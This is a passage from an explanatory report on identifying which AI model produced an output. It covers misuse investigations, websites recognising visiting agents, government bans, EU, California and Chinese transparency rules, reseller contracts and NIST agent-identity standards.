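In February 2026 the security firm Gambit Security reported that a hacker had used Claude to break into Mexican government agencies and steal data. Gambit's researchers had found a large collection of the hacker's conversations with Claude, and they identified the model from these records rather than from any fingerprint in the hacker's code. Anthropic then investigated and banned the accounts involved, which it could do because it had its own records.

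Without such records, an output may reveal very little about which model produced it. In May 2026 Google's threat intelligence group described attack code that it believed a criminal had developed with AI. The code contained textbook-style explanations and an invented severity score, both typical of language models. Google was highly confident that a model had helped but didn't name one, saying only that it didn't believe the model was Gemini.

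An investigator uses the model's identity mainly to find a company with account records, so the developer's name is enough at first. The exact version matters later, when the developer wants to repair a safeguard. Asking the wrong company does little harm as long as that company searches its own records and hands over only genuine matches. The harm would be much greater if it had to hand over large numbers of customers' conversations for the investigator to search. If the attacker ran published weights on a private machine, no provider will have logs, even if the attribution is accurate.

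#### A website identifying a visiting agent

A website may need to know that a visitor is an automated agent, who operates it, and whether its user has authorized a purchase. None of this requires knowing which model the agent uses. The operator has usually made no claim about the model for the site to check, so the site has little justification for inferring the model from clicks and pauses, as in the browser-trace study, or from preference questions, as in CAPTA.

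Some sites do have a better reason. A bank, for example, might allow only agents that have passed a particular security test. But the bank could ask the operator for a signed statement that the agent passed, and turn away agents without one. This would be more reliable than guessing, and an honest customer wouldn't lose access to their account because their agent happened to behave like a forbidden one.

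#### A government looking for users of a forbidden model

Several governments have banned DeepSeek from official devices. Like a buyer, a government that enforces such a ban on its contractors relies on their promise not to use the model, and can use the contract to secure the right to inspect their records. It also has to define the ban precisely, because a ban on Chinese models might or might not cover Composer 2, which an American company built on Chinese weights.

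Looking for private citizens who use a forbidden model is very different, because they have made no promise about it and someone wrongly named could face a fine or prison. Suppose 1,000 people in a population of a million use the model, and a writing test catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 1% of everyone else. It would flag 900 users and 9,990 innocent people. Only about 8% of the accusations would be right, and no government should punish people on evidence that weak.

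A perfect test would solve that problem, but it wouldn't show whether the ban is justified. The four questions can't settle this either, because they concern the attribution and not its purpose. If the government has banned a model to keep people from reading criticism, a more accurate test would only make the censorship more effective.

### What the law requires

Most laws about AI transparency deal with whether AI made something, and only a few require anyone to name the model.

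#### The European Union

Under Article 50 of the EU AI Act, providers of systems that generate text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognize it as artificial. The mark doesn't have to name the model. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, but in May the European Parliament and the member states agreed to give systems already on the market until 2 December.

Companies that build on a general-purpose model have a stronger right to information. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the EU AI Act has required the model's provider to give them documentation covering, among other things, its architecture, size, license, permitted uses and training data. Regulators can request more. Providers of free, open-source models don't have to supply this documentation unless the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk. People who use the finished product have no right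 to this documentation.

Under this scheme, a European company that wanted to build on Ox Alpha that August would apparently have had a right to documentation from a provider it couldn't name. The open-source exemption would be hard to invoke because the weights were not yet public, and Z.ai's offering the model for free doesn't by itself put it outside the Act. Z.ai could perhaps have met its duty by supplying the documentation through OpenRouter.

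The Act also requires high-risk systems, such as those used to screen job applicants, to record events automatically, and their operators generally have to keep these logs for at least six months. The agreement of May 2026 postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for most listed uses, including hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as elevators and toys. Chaturvedi and colleagues mistakenly write that these duties have applied since 2 August 2026, the original date. Even once the duties apply, the general logging rule won't expressly require a record of which model produced each output. However, a high-risk system's technical documentation must describe any pretrained systems from other companies, and regulators can demand to see it.

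#### California

The California AI Transparency Act comes closer to requiring attribution. It applies to companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors, and took effect on 2 August 2026 after the legislature postponed it from January. These companies must put a hidden disclosure in the images, video and audio their systems create. The disclosure must convey, as far as is technically feasible and reasonable, the company's name, the system's name and version number, the date and time, and a unique identifier. The companies must also offer a free tool that lets people read these disclosures.

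The law doesn't cover text, so it wouldn't help someone trying to attribute a report or a piece of code. It also requires the name of the system, which may not be the name of the model. The developer of a design application could apparently comply by giving the application's name and version, even if the developer had licensed the underlying image model from another company.

#### China

China's labeling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. Services must add visible labels to many kinds of AI-generated content and a hidden label to the file's metadata. The hidden label contains the service provider's name or code and a number for the content, but the rules don't require the model's name.

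In April 2024 the Cyberspace Administration of China told operators of AI applications that use a registered model to display its name and registration number in a prominent place or on the product page. Users can therefore learn the model's name without any testing, but if an application used several models, this information wouldn't show which one answered a particular question.

| Rule | What people can learn | Who can learn it | Does it name the model? |
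|---|---|---|---|
| EU marking | That AI produced the content | Anyone with a suitable detector | No |
| EU model documentation | How the model works and what it may be used for | Companies building on it, and regulators | Yes |
| EU logging, from December 2027 | What happened while a high-risk system ran | The system's operators, and regulators on request | Not expressly |
| California disclosure | The company, system, version and time | Anyone who uses the company's tool | Only if the system's name identifies it |
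| China's labeling rules | That AI produced the content, and whose service it was | Viewers, and anyone who reads the metadata | No |
| China's 2024 notice | The registered model behind an application | The application's users | Yes |

None of these rules gives an American customer who buys text through an API the right to know which model produced it. Ordinary fraud, advertising and contract law may help if the seller falsely named a model. If the seller said nothing, the customer depends on what the contract promises.

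### What contracts allow

Contracts can protect anonymity as well as disclosure. OpenRouter's current terms for stealth models, the *Stealth Program End User License Agreement* (2026), date from September, after the Ox Alpha preview. They allow OpenRouter to withhold a provider's name at the provider's request. The provider receives a hashed identifier instead of the user's name, and OpenRouter promises to forbid providers by contract from trying to identify users. These terms give individuals fairly good protection, but a company's code may well reveal which company it belongs to.

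The new terms do resolve the contradiction over training. A provider may train on users' content only if the model's listing discloses this. Users must confirm that they have the right to share whatever they submit, and may not submit health or financial information.

It is less clear whether these terms allow fingerprinting. They prohibit trying to obtain a model's source code, extracting data without authorization, and publishing "confidential technical information regarding the performance" of the model. Counting tokens doesn't reveal source code, and a figure that the API shows every user is hardly confidential. But a provider could argue that thousands of test questions amount to extraction or excessive use, and OpenRouter can suspend a user on suspicion of a breach alone. A researcher who wants to publish an audit would be wise to ask first.

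The terms between a model provider and a reseller can affect a buyer who has never seen them. OpenAI (2025) forbids its business customers to resell or lease access to their accounts, so someone who buys resold access could get the right model and still lose it without warning. A legitimate reseller can avoid this uncertainty by showing customers who made the model and who is responsible for the sale. AWS's *Serverless Third-Party Models on Amazon Bedrock* lists AI21 Labs as the seller of its own models and AWS as the seller of the Qwen models, which Alibaba developed.

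A buyer who needs to know which model is used should have a contract that, at a minimum, names the model and version, lists any permitted substitutes, and requires notice of changes. The contract should also allow testing, because a clause naming the model is hard to enforce without it, and require the seller to keep routing records long enough to settle a dispute.

### Identity standards for agents

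American standards work on AI agents is concentrating on who operates them and what they may do. In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced an initiative on standards for AI agents. The same month, its cybersecurity center published a concept paper on how organizations could identify agents, control their access and keep records of their actions. The paper considers adapting existing standards, including OAuth, which people use to give an application limited access to an account, and SPIFFE, which gives programs cryptographic identities.

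Under such a scheme, an agent booking a flight could present a signed credential showing which company operates it, that a customer has authorized it, and how much it may spend. The airline could check the credential without learning anything about the model. The operator could also change the model without changing the credential.

That would give most websites what they need, and remove their best excuse for fingerprinting visitors. After an accident, it would show an investigator whom to ask, though it wouldn't identify the model. If the agent booked 400 seats by mistake, the airline would have the operator's name and the time of each request, and the operator's logs should show which model made the bookings. The operator could add the model's name to the credential for a customer or regulator entitled to know it, but would have to leave the name out of copies sent to anyone else.
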